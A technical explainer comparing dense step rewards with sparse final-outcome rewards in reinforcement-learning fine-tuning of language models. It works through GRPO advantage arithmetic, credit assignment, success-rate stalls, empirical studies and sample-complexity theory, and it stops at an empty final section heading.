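# Dense intermediate rewards and sparse final-outcome rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

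## What is the difference between rewarding steps and rewarding the final answer?

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or a person scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning for mathematics and coding because a computer can check a numerical answer or run a program against tests. An *outcome reward* is a score based only on the final result, while a *step reward*, often called a process reward in the literature, is a score for an intermediate step.

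A school algebra problem will serve as the running example. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used it to show how people can grade a model's working line by line. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. A model might write:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
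2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. So 5x = 6x − 14.
5. So x = 14.

Working like this, written before the answer, is called a *chain of thought*. The model produces it one token at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the problem and the text so far. The rule that supplies those probabilities is the *policy*, which in practice is the model itself. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, is a *rollout*. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same problem can produce both right and wrong rollouts. A *verifier* checks whether each one is right. Here it could be a few lines of code that compare the last number with 14 and return a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

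### From a reward to an update

Training should raise the average reward, but nobody can differentiate a verifier: the correctness of "14" is not a smooth function of the model's weights. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round this. The average reward is a sum over all possible rollouts, each contributing its probability times its reward, and only the probability depends on the weights. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p then turns the gradient of that sum into an average over rollouts that the policy itself samples:

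$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ is the weights, J is the average reward, x is the prompt, y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t, and R(τ) is the reward for the whole rollout τ. Each term ∇log π is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely at that position. To follow the policy gradient, we sample some rollouts, find this direction for every token, and move the weights along it in proportion to the rollout's reward.

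Used raw, the formula is noisy, so practitioners replace the reward with an *advantage*: how much better the rollout did than some baseline. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the average update alone, since probabilities must sum to one and any push that raises all of them cancels out. Older methods train a second network, a critic, to estimate the baseline at every token. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

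$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. (The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and penalises drift away from the starting model.) *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. Four are enough to see the arithmetic.

| Rollout | First mistake | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none; ends with x = 14 | 1 | +1.73 |
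| B | line 5: writes x = −14 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | line 1: takes the denominator as 7 − 3x | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | line 2: sets the fraction equal to 5/2 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so A gets 0.75/0.433 and each of the others −0.25/0.433. (With four equal rewards every advantage would be zero and the group would produce no update.)

Outcome-only GRPO then gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, that of the whole rollout. Rollout B set up the problem correctly, did three lines of correct algebra and lost a sign in the last line. The update makes all five of B's lines less likely, with the same weight per token as it applies to C, which was wrong from the start. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, give this penalty on good steps as the usual reason for proposing step rewards. The general problem of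 working out which steps caused a rollout's result is called *credit assignment*.

GRPO does assign some credit within a rollout when rollouts share an opening. Suppose A and B agree token for token through line 4. On lines 2 to 4, which C and D do not share, the update combines A's advantage of +1.73 with B's −0.58, for an average of +0.58. A reward of one half would earn the same advantage in this group, and half of the rollouts that pass through those lines ended correctly. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this holds in general, given a common form of the loss and a single update per batch. They also found that shared openings are very frequent in real training runs on maths problems. But the averaging works only where rollouts match exactly. If B had worded line 2 differently, its sound algebra would have received the full penalty of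 −0.58 in that update.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that gives a reward at the end of each step. The algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onward. The scores here follow the rule that *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applied to human annotations, where steps count as correct until the first major mistake, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. The four rollouts then contain ten correct steps and ten incorrect ones, whose scores normalise to +1 and −1.

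| Rollout | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

B now gets credit for its set-up and a penalty only for the line with the mistake. D's first line still gets −3 even though it is correct, because the sum includes the rewards for every later line. Step rewards assign credit more precisely, but how precisely depends on how the algorithm adds them up.

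### Timing, grading and basis

A *sparse* reward is rarely informative and is usually a single number at the end. A *dense* reward gives information at many points or in many gradations, so a reward can be dense in one way and not the other. Writers often use "outcome reward" and "sparse reward" almost interchangeably, and likewise "process" and "dense". For instance, *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes outcome rewards as inherently sparse, since they arrive only if the task succeeds, and offers a method for turning them into dense process rewards. It helps to ask separately when a reward arrives, how finely it is graded, and what it is based on.

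Code generation shows that timing and grading come apart. A programming problem usually comes with a set of K tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compare two rewards built on the same tests:

$$R_{\text{pass}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k,\qquad R_{\text{bin}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } R_{\text{pass}}=1\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

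where s<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails. A program that passes 17 tests out of 20 earns 0.85 under the first and nothing under the second. Both rewards arrive once, after the model has finished writing, and neither gives any line of the program a score of its own. Yet the first is much denser. Among the groups in which rewards differed at all, Li and colleagues found three or more distinct values in 77.5%, and 47.2% of the individual rollouts scored somewhere between 0 and 1. Rewards of this kind give *partial credit*.

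Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, do something similar with a toy task in which the model must produce a specific film quotation. Their dense reward depends on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions separate the output from the target. They call it dense but note that it gives no reward per token.

Rewards also differ in the evidence they are based on. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who evaluates an intermediate step might judge the step itself or might rely on an evaluation of what it led to. They used both sorts of label to train two reward models (models that predict a score), which give the same kind of verdict after every step. One learned from human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. The other learned from labels that marked every step of a solution according to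 whether its final answer was right.

In one example from Uesato and colleagues, a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The question is how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly got six a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the correct answer of 12. An answer check gives this solution full marks, and so does a step label copied from the final answer, but a person would reject the claim about days. Uesato and colleagues chose the example because it is so bad, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

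Human step labels rest on the overseer's view of each step, but in practice they are not completely separate from the final answer. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step positive, neutral or negative. Under the detailed instructions, a neutral step is reasonable, correct and easy to verify, a positive step also moves towards the solution, and any other step is negative. The labellers had no worked solution, but they did have the correct final answer, which could have influenced their view of a step. Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores intermediate steps. They tested it by having it pick the best of many finished solutions, but did not train a policy against it.

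A *Monte-Carlo step reward* gives each step a number, as a human label does, but bases it on final answers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they let a model continue from the step several times (eight in their experiments) and check the final answers. Their soft estimate is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. Their hard estimate is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Suppose six of eight continuations from line 4 of rollout B reach 14, and none does once B has written x = −14. The soft estimates are then 0.75 and 0, and the hard ones 1 and 0. Singh and colleagues use the change in estimated value as the credit, which here would put −0.75 on the last line. None of this involves checking whether the algebra is sound. On the mask problem, continuations from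 the garbled sentence would probably still reach 12, so the sentence would score well.

| Reward | When it arrives | How finely it is graded | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Once, at the end | Pass or fail | The final result |
| Share of tests passed | Once, at the end | Partial credit | The final result |
| Human step label | At each step | Three categories | An overseer's view of the step |
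| Monte-Carlo step reward | At each step | A fraction (soft) or pass/fail (hard) | The results the step led to |

In training from human preferences, a reward model fitted to people's comparisons gives each complete response a single, finely graded score based on opinion. Process-based supervision, an alignment proposal, would reward steps because an overseer endorses them in advance. The proposal concerns what rewards are based on, so adding more frequent rewards does not by itself satisfy it.

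### The reward-sparsity argument

The usual argument for step rewards is that they should make learning faster on hard, many-step tasks, or make it possible at all. If a policy almost never completes a task, almost every rollout gets a reward of zero, and training has nothing to reinforce. Step rewards give information about attempts that fall short, so the policy can improve gradually until complete successes are common enough to learn from.

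Clay and colleagues, for example, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem that it solved in about 4% of attempts. Its success rate rose to about 10% with a pass-or-fail answer check, and to 92% with a judge model that gave credit for any of five known components of the solution. Judging was unusually easy because the researchers had worked out the components of that one problem beforehand. Besides giving partial credit, the judge graded the working, while the check graded only the answer. The sparsity argument doesn't depend on whether the reward is based on the working or the answer. It implies that partial credit at the end could serve as well as a reward at every step, provided that the policy's failures earn different scores and attempts nearer to success score higher.

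## Why can a reward paid only at the end stall training?

GRPO makes no update from a group in which every rollout earns the same reward, and with a pass-or-fail reward and a hard problem, most groups are like this. Let p be the policy's *success rate* on a prompt, meaning the probability that a single rollout earns the reward, and let G be the number of rollouts in a group. The policy samples each rollout independently, so the whole group fails with probability

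$$P(\text{all fail})=(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, the numbers are:

| Success rate p | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Groups that give an update | Variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | almost never | 57.0% | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | almost never | 7.7% | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | almost never | 0.8% | 0.0010 |

At a success rate of p = 0.001, the policy has to produce about 125 groups of eight, or 1,000 rollouts, for each group that gives an update. Larger groups don't solve this, because the chance of seeing a success depends on the total number of rollouts, and an even chance of at least one success takes 693. The updates are rare but not weak, since GRPO gives a lone success among eight an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38.

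Training stalls in the same way on problems that are too easy. When each rollout succeeds with probability p = 0.9, all eight succeed 43% of the time. *AutoScaffold* (2026) reports a mathematics run with eight rollouts per problem, in which a teacher model was already adding hints to the problems. Out of 2,560 problems, 575 had eight failures and 156 had eight successes, so 28.6% gave no signal.

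The last column of the table matters because p(1 − p) is also a factor in the average update. Take p itself as the baseline. A successful rollout then has an advantage of 1 − p and occurs with probability p, while a failed one has an advantage of −p and occurs with probability 1 − p. Both products have size p(1 − p), so the policy gradient for the prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta J=p(1-p)\left(\bar g_{\text{success}}-\bar g_{\text{failure}}\right)$$

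where each ḡ is the average direction that would make a rollout of that kind more likely. The factor peaks at p = 1/2 and is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so in large groups its average update scales with the square root of p(1 − p), which peaks at the same place.) The measured gains in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) have this shape. Problems that the policy had solved one to six times out of eight improved by 0.16 to 0.18 by its next visit, against 0.05 and 0.02 at the two ends of the range.

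Many training recipes therefore drop uniform groups or pick prompts of medium difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists a number of them. Such filtering saves computation, but it also discards the hard problems that the model can't yet solve, as Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) note in *POPE*.

### The ten-step example

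Suppose a task takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. A rollout then succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or about once in 1,024 attempts. If each step is instead rewarded in turn, and the policy retains a step once it has found it, each step takes two tries on average and the whole task takes about twenty. For a twenty-step task, a reward given only at the end takes over a million attempts on average to reach, while rewarding each step takes about forty tries.

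The figure of twenty is too low for real training, because a policy doesn't permanently learn a step from one correct try. But the difference between exponential and linear growth would remain with a more realistic number of tries per step.

Partial credit at the end has a similar effect. If the policy's only reward were a final score equal to the number of steps it completed before its first mistake, the scores in a group of eight would differ 99.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a pass-or-fail reward.

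The example also assumes that the steps are necessary, checkable, and known in advance. The first assumption can fail in the algebra problem about the fraction. A model could write the numerator as 2k and the denominator as 5k, set 5k = 6k − 7, and get k = 7 and a numerator of 14. This solution is correct and shorter, but it never contains the line 5x = 2(3x − 7). A reward for writing that line would push the model away from a good method.

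Useful steps are hard to check when they change nothing measurable. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that handle retail customer service by calling software tools. To exchange an item, an agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order and find the replacement before it changes the database. Success took five to eight calls, but in 98% of rollouts all the measurable progress came on the one turn when the agent wrote the change. Lookups don't alter the database, so a program that compares database states can't tell a useful lookup from a pointless one.

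The method still requires someone to know the steps in advance, so it is limited to problems people can already break down, as Clay and colleagues did when they divided their competition problem into five milestones.

### Exploration and credit assignment

People propose dense rewards as a remedy for two different problems. In the *exploration* problem, the policy never samples a success, so it has nothing to reinforce. In the credit-assignment problem, successes do occur, but the policy learns slowly from them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, observes that current methods treat the two as independent. A reward can help with one and do nothing for the other:

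| Reward | Can it rank rollouts when all of them fail? | Can it give different steps different credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | No | Only through shared openings |
| Share of tests passed | Yes, if the failures pass different shares | Only through shared openings |
| Monte-Carlo step reward | Only if some continuation succeeds | Yes |
| Reward for known milestones, paid at each step | Yes, if the failures reach different milestones | Yes |

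Monte-Carlo methods give a reward at every step, but if no continuation from any step reaches the right answer, every step's estimated value is zero, and so is the change in value from one step to the next.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named endpoint, given a list of the graph's connections. With ten branches of length ten, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded. They tried plain outcome training and three methods meant to improve on it. VinePPO credits each step with the change in Monte-Carlo value. Rewarding Progress adds similar credit to the outcome reward but estimates it with a separate model, called a prover. The third method changes the objective so that one success among several attempts is enough. All four methods finished with a success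 rate of zero, although the researchers ran the two step-reward methods about five times longer than the others.

On graphs with three branches of length three, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods solved the task. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than plain outcome training, though each iteration took longer. The step rewards therefore helped only when the model already had some successes to learn from.

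Prakash and Buvanesh also tried to get Rewarding Progress to work with two better provers, which already solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These produced non-zero step credit about 50% and 60% of the time, but the policy still failed and often ended up repeating characters. The researchers think the provers behaved too differently from the policy for their credit to be useful. They wrote several of the methods themselves because no official code existed, so their implementations might have caused some of the failures. They also didn't test a reward for known milestones, such as the number of correct nodes at the start of the path, which wouldn't have required any successful attempts.

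In the retail experiments, Zhou and colleagues took a single batch of rollouts for each random seed and made one update from it under each of several rewards. The untrained model scored 0.522 on a graded measure of held-out tasks. A pass-or-fail reward lowered the score to 0.484, while partial credit for the database fields, applied equally to every turn, raised it to 0.563. A reward with only three levels raised it to 0.560. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to groups in which every rollout failed outright, where partial credit still produced an update and how finely it was graded hardly mattered.

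They then kept the partial credit but concentrated it on the turns where the database changed, and the score fell to 0.510. Putting it on random turns gave 0.513. So the benefit came from ranking the failures, and trying to assign credit more precisely removed it. The experiment covers one update and at most five seeds, and the confidence interval for the gap between partial credit and pass-or-fail rewards is 0.009 to 0.149, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

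### Targets the model almost never hits

Clay and colleagues varied the starting success rate across models in their film-quotation task. The edit-distance reward is 1 − D/n, where D is the number of edits separating the output from the quotation and n is the length of the longer string. The sparse reward requires the full quotation and deducts something for extra text. These are the success rates for the unmodified models:

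| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At a base-model success rate of 3.52%, a quarter of groups of eight would contain a success, and the sparse reward was enough after a plateau of about 40 steps. At 0.48%, fewer than 4% of groups would, and the dense reward made a large difference. Neither reward worked for the model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples. Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with vanishing support in the base model. Their quotation results support this at 0.48%, but not for the model with no successes. A likely reason is that edit distance ranks near misses well but not unrelated sentences, whose small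 differences in score mostly reflect length and chance overlaps of letters.

The dense reward did worse than the sparse reward on models that already produced the quotation often. Clay and colleagues had fine-tuned these models on the quotation beforehand, and the models ended with fewer exact matches under the edit-distance reward than under the sparse one. An output that is nearly right already gets most of the edit-distance reward.

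The researchers designed the partial credit more carefully for the competition problem, which was to count the integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The five milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, increasing to encourage the policy to continue. The correct answer, 117, earned 1. An answer of 118, which comes from counting the origin twice, earned 0.6. The researchers deducted credit for repetitive reasoning and for omitting the final answer box.

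This reward raised the success rate from about 4% to 92%, while the answer check raised it to only 10%. However, successes aren't very rare at a starting rate of 4%. Over a quarter of groups of eight would contain one, about the same as for Qwen2-7B on the quotation, where the sparse reward worked almost perfectly. So the starting success rate alone doesn't predict whether training will stall. Perhaps one fixed sentence is easier to reinforce than a long derivation that differs each time, in which case the maths result would be partly due to credit assignment.

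Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer, 117, before reinforcement learning began. Under the dense reward, its average score rose to about 0.6, but it never answered 117. The five milestones are worth 0.6 in total, and the near miss of 118 also scores 0.6, so the model seems to have earned nearly all the available partial credit.

In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared dense and sparse rewards on a task that needs no human labels. They removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from a document, shuffled them, and trained a model to put them back in order. The 14,000 training documents averaged 49,000 tokens. The sparse reward is 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, provided the answer uses each paragraph exactly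 once. Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a random order almost never earns the sparse reward. On average, though, it puts one paragraph in the right place and earns a dense reward of 1/8.

On RULER, a separate benchmark of long-document skills, training with the dense reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 58.76 to 67.12 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 68.86 to 72.20. With the sparse reward, Llama did about as well, but Qwen did much worse. Xiao and colleagues suggest that rare positive rewards made training unstable, but this hypothesis doesn't explain why only one model did much worse.

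The training schedule probably made the sparse reward look better than it would have on the hardest documents alone. Training began with two missing paragraphs and worked up to eight, so the policy trained on problems where success was common before reaching those where it was rare. With two missing paragraphs, the answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the dense and sparse rewards are identical. The schedule also helped with the dense reward. When the researchers shuffled the difficulty levels together, the scores fell to 65.00 for Llama and 69.82 for Qwen.

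### Starting from no success at all

"No success" in an experiment means no success in a limited number of tries. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try would fail all of 128 tries 88% of the time. Experiments that start from a measured success rate of zero may therefore include problems the model can solve, but only extremely rarely.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the clearest case of partial credit overcoming a start with no complete successes. Sun, Cao and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, an old browser game about building factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, into programming puzzles with a syntax no model had seen. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model had no complete success in 128 tries. Rewarding only complete success did not improve the model. Rewarding the share of tests passed improved the score for about 100 steps,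 but it then levelled off with complete solutions still below 0.01%.

Sun and colleagues succeeded by starting with partial credit and then switching to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the policy solved fewer than 1% of attempts, and then its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%. Each training step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of one in a thousand would have supplied something to reinforce in about half the steps. Partial credit only had to raise the success rate from almost zero to slightly higher, and the pass-or-fail reward could then raise it the rest of the way. The same method failed on a harder family of problems, where the share of tests passed rose modestly but the policy produced no complete solutions.

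Adding easier training examples can prevent the stall without any dense reward. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed graphs with five branches of length five into the training data in equal proportion, a model trained only on the outcome reward learned to solve the large graphs that all four methods had failed on. Some other easier graphs did not help with the large ones. With only two branches, the model learned to explore two and then commit to an answer. With branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. A mixture of all the sizes did work, so developers do not have to guess the right difficulty.

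Sun and colleagues also found that success depends on what the easier problems teach. Their target puzzles required a factory to recognise a colour sequence. The model mastered them almost completely after practising another kind of pattern matching, but not after practising puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers.

Qu and colleagues found that easy examples helped less in mathematics. They took 256 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts and trained on them together with 256 easier ones. Performance on the hard problems improved faster at first than when training on them alone, but it levelled off lower. In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly and an unrelated one slowed it down a lot. Qu and colleagues blame *ray interference*, the tendency of training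 to concentrate on problems where the policy already earns some reward. The p(1 − p) factor is consistent with this explanation, since a problem with p near zero contributes almost nothing to the average update. Easy examples seem to help when they teach a skill that the hard problem needs. The graph puzzles suited this unusually well because every size requires the same search.

Another way to raise p without changing the pass-or-fail reward is to write the beginning of the solution for the model. In the ten-step example, a rollout that starts after step seven, with three steps left, succeeds one time in eight. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that the average reward on hard competition-style problems rose from 0.091 with no help to 0.790 with the full prefix. Qu and colleagues used the shortest opening of a human solution that let the model succeed at least once, and trained on equal numbers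 of problems with and without it. This raised the share of hard problems solved within eight tries by about 13% relative to the mixtures with easy problems, and the improvement carried over to the problems without the opening.

However, one success may not teach the model anything general. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, a teacher's derivation raised the success rate from 12% to 59% on the problems it covered, but did not raise it on neighbouring problems.

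### How often is success that rare?

Pretraining removes much of the need for a language model to explore during reinforcement learning. A randomly initialised network would essentially never produce a correct line of algebra, while a pretrained one often solves the whole problem. In the *AutoScaffold* run, 71% of the problems had both successes and failures among eight attempts, though hints contributed to this. Theorists call the probability that a base model assigns to good responses its *coverage*, and use it in theorems about what a model can learn from outcome rewards.

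When successes are already common, ranking the failures may add little. Li and colleagues' main comparison for programming was between pass-or-fail rewards and pass-rate rewards, which give partial credit. Training with partial credit improved results faster early on, but the two ended at 40.6% and 40.9% on held-out problems. On the training problems, the partial-credit model solved 45 that the pass-or-fail model missed, the pass-or-fail model solved 52 that the partial-credit model missed, and both failed on 774. Starting with partial credit and then switching to pass-or-fail, much as Sun and colleagues did, gave 40.6%.

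On many problems, p is still close to zero. Qu and colleagues' model got at least one correct answer in 32 tries on fewer than half the problems in DAPO-Math, a widely used training set. Software engineering can be even harder. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run in which a 14-billion-parameter model tried to fix real bugs. After 146 training steps, only about 5% of rollouts passed any tests, so even a reward for the share of tests passed would have been zero nearly every time.

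Whether a reward is too sparse thus depends on both the task and the model, and it changes as the model improves. Once a policy solves a problem one time in ten, 57% of groups of eight attempts produce an update. The main argument for step rewards then has to be that they improve credit assignment, rather than that they help exploration.

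## Is learning from outcomes provably harder than learning from steps?

How much harder it is to learn from outcomes depends mainly on whether good behaviour already appears in the training data or in the base model's samples. If it does, a learner given only total rewards needs moderately more data than one given a reward for each step. Otherwise, the gap can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

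Theorists distinguish *statistical* difficulty, the amount of data a learner needs if computation is unlimited, from *computational* difficulty, the amount of work it has to do, such as the number of responses it must sample. They model a task as H steps, with H called the *horizon*. At each step, the policy starts in some state and takes an action that leads to the next state.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

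Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, start with a fixed set of rollouts from some earlier policy. The learner sees the states and actions in each rollout, but the only reward it sees is the total, which the researchers assume is the sum of the step rewards. Their method turns this into step-labelled data:

1. Using half of the rollouts, fit a function that assigns a reward to each state and action, so that the assigned rewards add up as closely as possible to the known totals.
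2. Use the fitted function to label every step in the other half.
3. Run any algorithm designed for step rewards on the labelled half.

The conversion adds an error of at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of rollouts, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions (one of which must be the true one), and C measures how well the data covers the behaviour of interest. If the task becomes twice as long and C stays the same, eight times as much data is enough to keep the error from rising. This growth is *polynomial*, whereas exponential growth would multiply the data needed by a fixed factor with every extra step.

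C is the *state-action concentrability*. For each state and action, we divide the probability that the policy being evaluated reaches that state and takes that action by the same probability for the policy that produced the data. C is the largest of these ratios.

In the ten-step example, suppose each step offers two options and the state is just the step number. The data comes from a policy that chooses at random, and the policy to evaluate always chooses correctly. At every step, the good policy takes the right option with probability 1 and the random policy takes it with probability 1/2, so C is 2. For whole rollouts, the ratio is 1,024, because the good policy always produces the perfect rollout and the random policy produces it with probability 1/1,024. Theorists had expected learning from outcomes to be much harder because they thought the amount of data it needs depended on the whole-rollout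 ratio.

Jia and colleagues use their Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma to rule out the possibility that errors in the fitted rewards cancel in the data but not for a new policy. This would happen if the rewards were too high on one step and too low on another, so that the totals matched only in the data.

Step rewards fitted to outcomes can be wrong individually and still give the right total for any policy. Suppose a journey passes through a town with two roads in and two roads out. We know the total time for each of the four routes, and we fit a time to each road so that the totals are correct. Both roads in must have the same error, because swapping one for the other leaves the error in the total at zero. Both roads out must have the opposite error. The fit might put ten minutes too many on each road in and ten too few on each road out, but the total would be right for any traveller,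 whichever roads they prefer.

In a longer task, the same reasoning applies at every state. How the policy reached a state has no effect on what happens afterwards, so later errors can't depend on earlier ones in a way that cancels them. If the errors before a state varied widely, the total error would vary too, and the fit would be noticeably poor. States with widely varying errors must therefore be rare in the data, and a new policy visits them at most C times as often as they appear there. At all other states, the errors before and after the state are nearly constant, which keeps the total error small.

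The simple version of the method needs data that covers every policy the algorithm might choose. Jia and colleagues also give a more cautious version that needs data covering only the best policy.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that when each of a rollout's H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, a learner that sees only the total needs about H⁴/ε² rollouts to come within ε of the best policy. The known lower bound for a learner that sees the reward at each step is H³/ε². The extra factor of H is unavoidable even in a simple chain with one state per step and two actions, and it comes entirely from summing H rewards into one number.

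### Pass-or-fail rewards

The assumption that rewards add up is important. An answer check usually gives a reward of 1 only if every necessary step is correct, which is closer to a product than a sum. Ren and Xie prove that with such a reward, any method may need exponentially many rollouts, even when C is at most 2.

A lock with H two-way switches, one for each step, illustrates the problem. The data consists of random settings, each labeled "open" or "shut". Nearly every label is "shut", which rules out only one combination. Under Ren and Xie's bound, getting the expected success rate within 1/8 of the best possible can take at least 256 rollouts for ten steps and 262,144 for twenty. If the labels showed which switches were right, a single rollout would reveal the whole combination.

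If each label instead gave the number of correct switches, the reward would be a sum again and the polynomial bound would apply, so partial credit at the end would be enough, as in the ten-step example.

The theorem applies to answer checks if we treat the reward as a sum in which every step but the last earns zero, and if the last state contains the whole response. A language model meets the second condition because its state is all the text so far. But this also means that two different responses never end in the same state, so C becomes the whole-rollout ratio. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each token as an action. Their theorem remains true, but it gives no reason to expect learning from either kind of feedback to take little data.

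Suppose a base language model solves a problem with probability p, and we want a policy that gives only the base model's correct responses, in the same proportions. This policy makes each correct response 1/p times as likely as the base model does, so the whole-rollout ratio is 1/p. If the base model solves the problem one time in four, the ratio is 4, however long the solution is.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, call such a ratio the coverage coefficient. Informally, it is the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), coverage is necessary and sufficient for success both in post-training and in sampling many responses and keeping the best.

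### An exponential gap when the learner explores

Jia and colleagues study data that is fixed in advance, but in most fine-tuning the policy generates its own. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to this case. It replaces concentrability with *coverability*, which is the concentrability of the best possible dataset for the task, measured on the policy that this dataset covers worst.

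When coverability is bounded, the algorithm needs a number of rollouts proportional to the product of coverability, H³/ε², and a term for the complexity of the functions it has to learn. This is within a factor of about H of what a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards, so the two kinds of feedback are again nearly equivalent.

However, Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task where the gap is exponential. The task hides a direction v in a space of d dimensions, and the policy's first action is to guess a direction a from a long list. The second action makes no difference. The rewards for the two steps are

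$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[1+\langle a,v\rangle+\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle-b)\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big]$$

where ⟨a,v⟩ measures how closely the guess points in the hidden direction. It equals 1 for the correct guess and is at most b for every other direction on the list. When we add the two rewards, the ⟨a,v⟩ terms cancel:

$$r_1+r_2=\tfrac23+\tfrac13\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle-b)$$

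With b = 2/3, as in the proof, every wrong guess has an average total of 2/3 and the correct guess has 7/9. A learner that sees only the total can't tell how close a wrong guess is to the correct one, so it has to search the list. In 100 dimensions the list can contain about 640 million directions.

With step feedback, the second reward falls steadily as the guess gets closer to v. Because the relationship is linear, about d different guesses would be enough to calculate v if there were no noise. With noise, existing algorithms need about d²/ε² rollouts.

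This doesn't contradict the near-equivalence result, because the task's coverability coefficient is enormous. Each policy can go in a different direction, and no dataset covers hundreds of millions of directions well. Step feedback succeeds without coverage because it reveals a linear pattern, hidden in the total reward, that lets the learner draw conclusions about directions it has never tried.

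The exact cancellation is contrived and would be surprising in a real reward. But it is common for a final reward to stay flat until the policy gets everything right, as it does with an answer check.

### The base-model barrier

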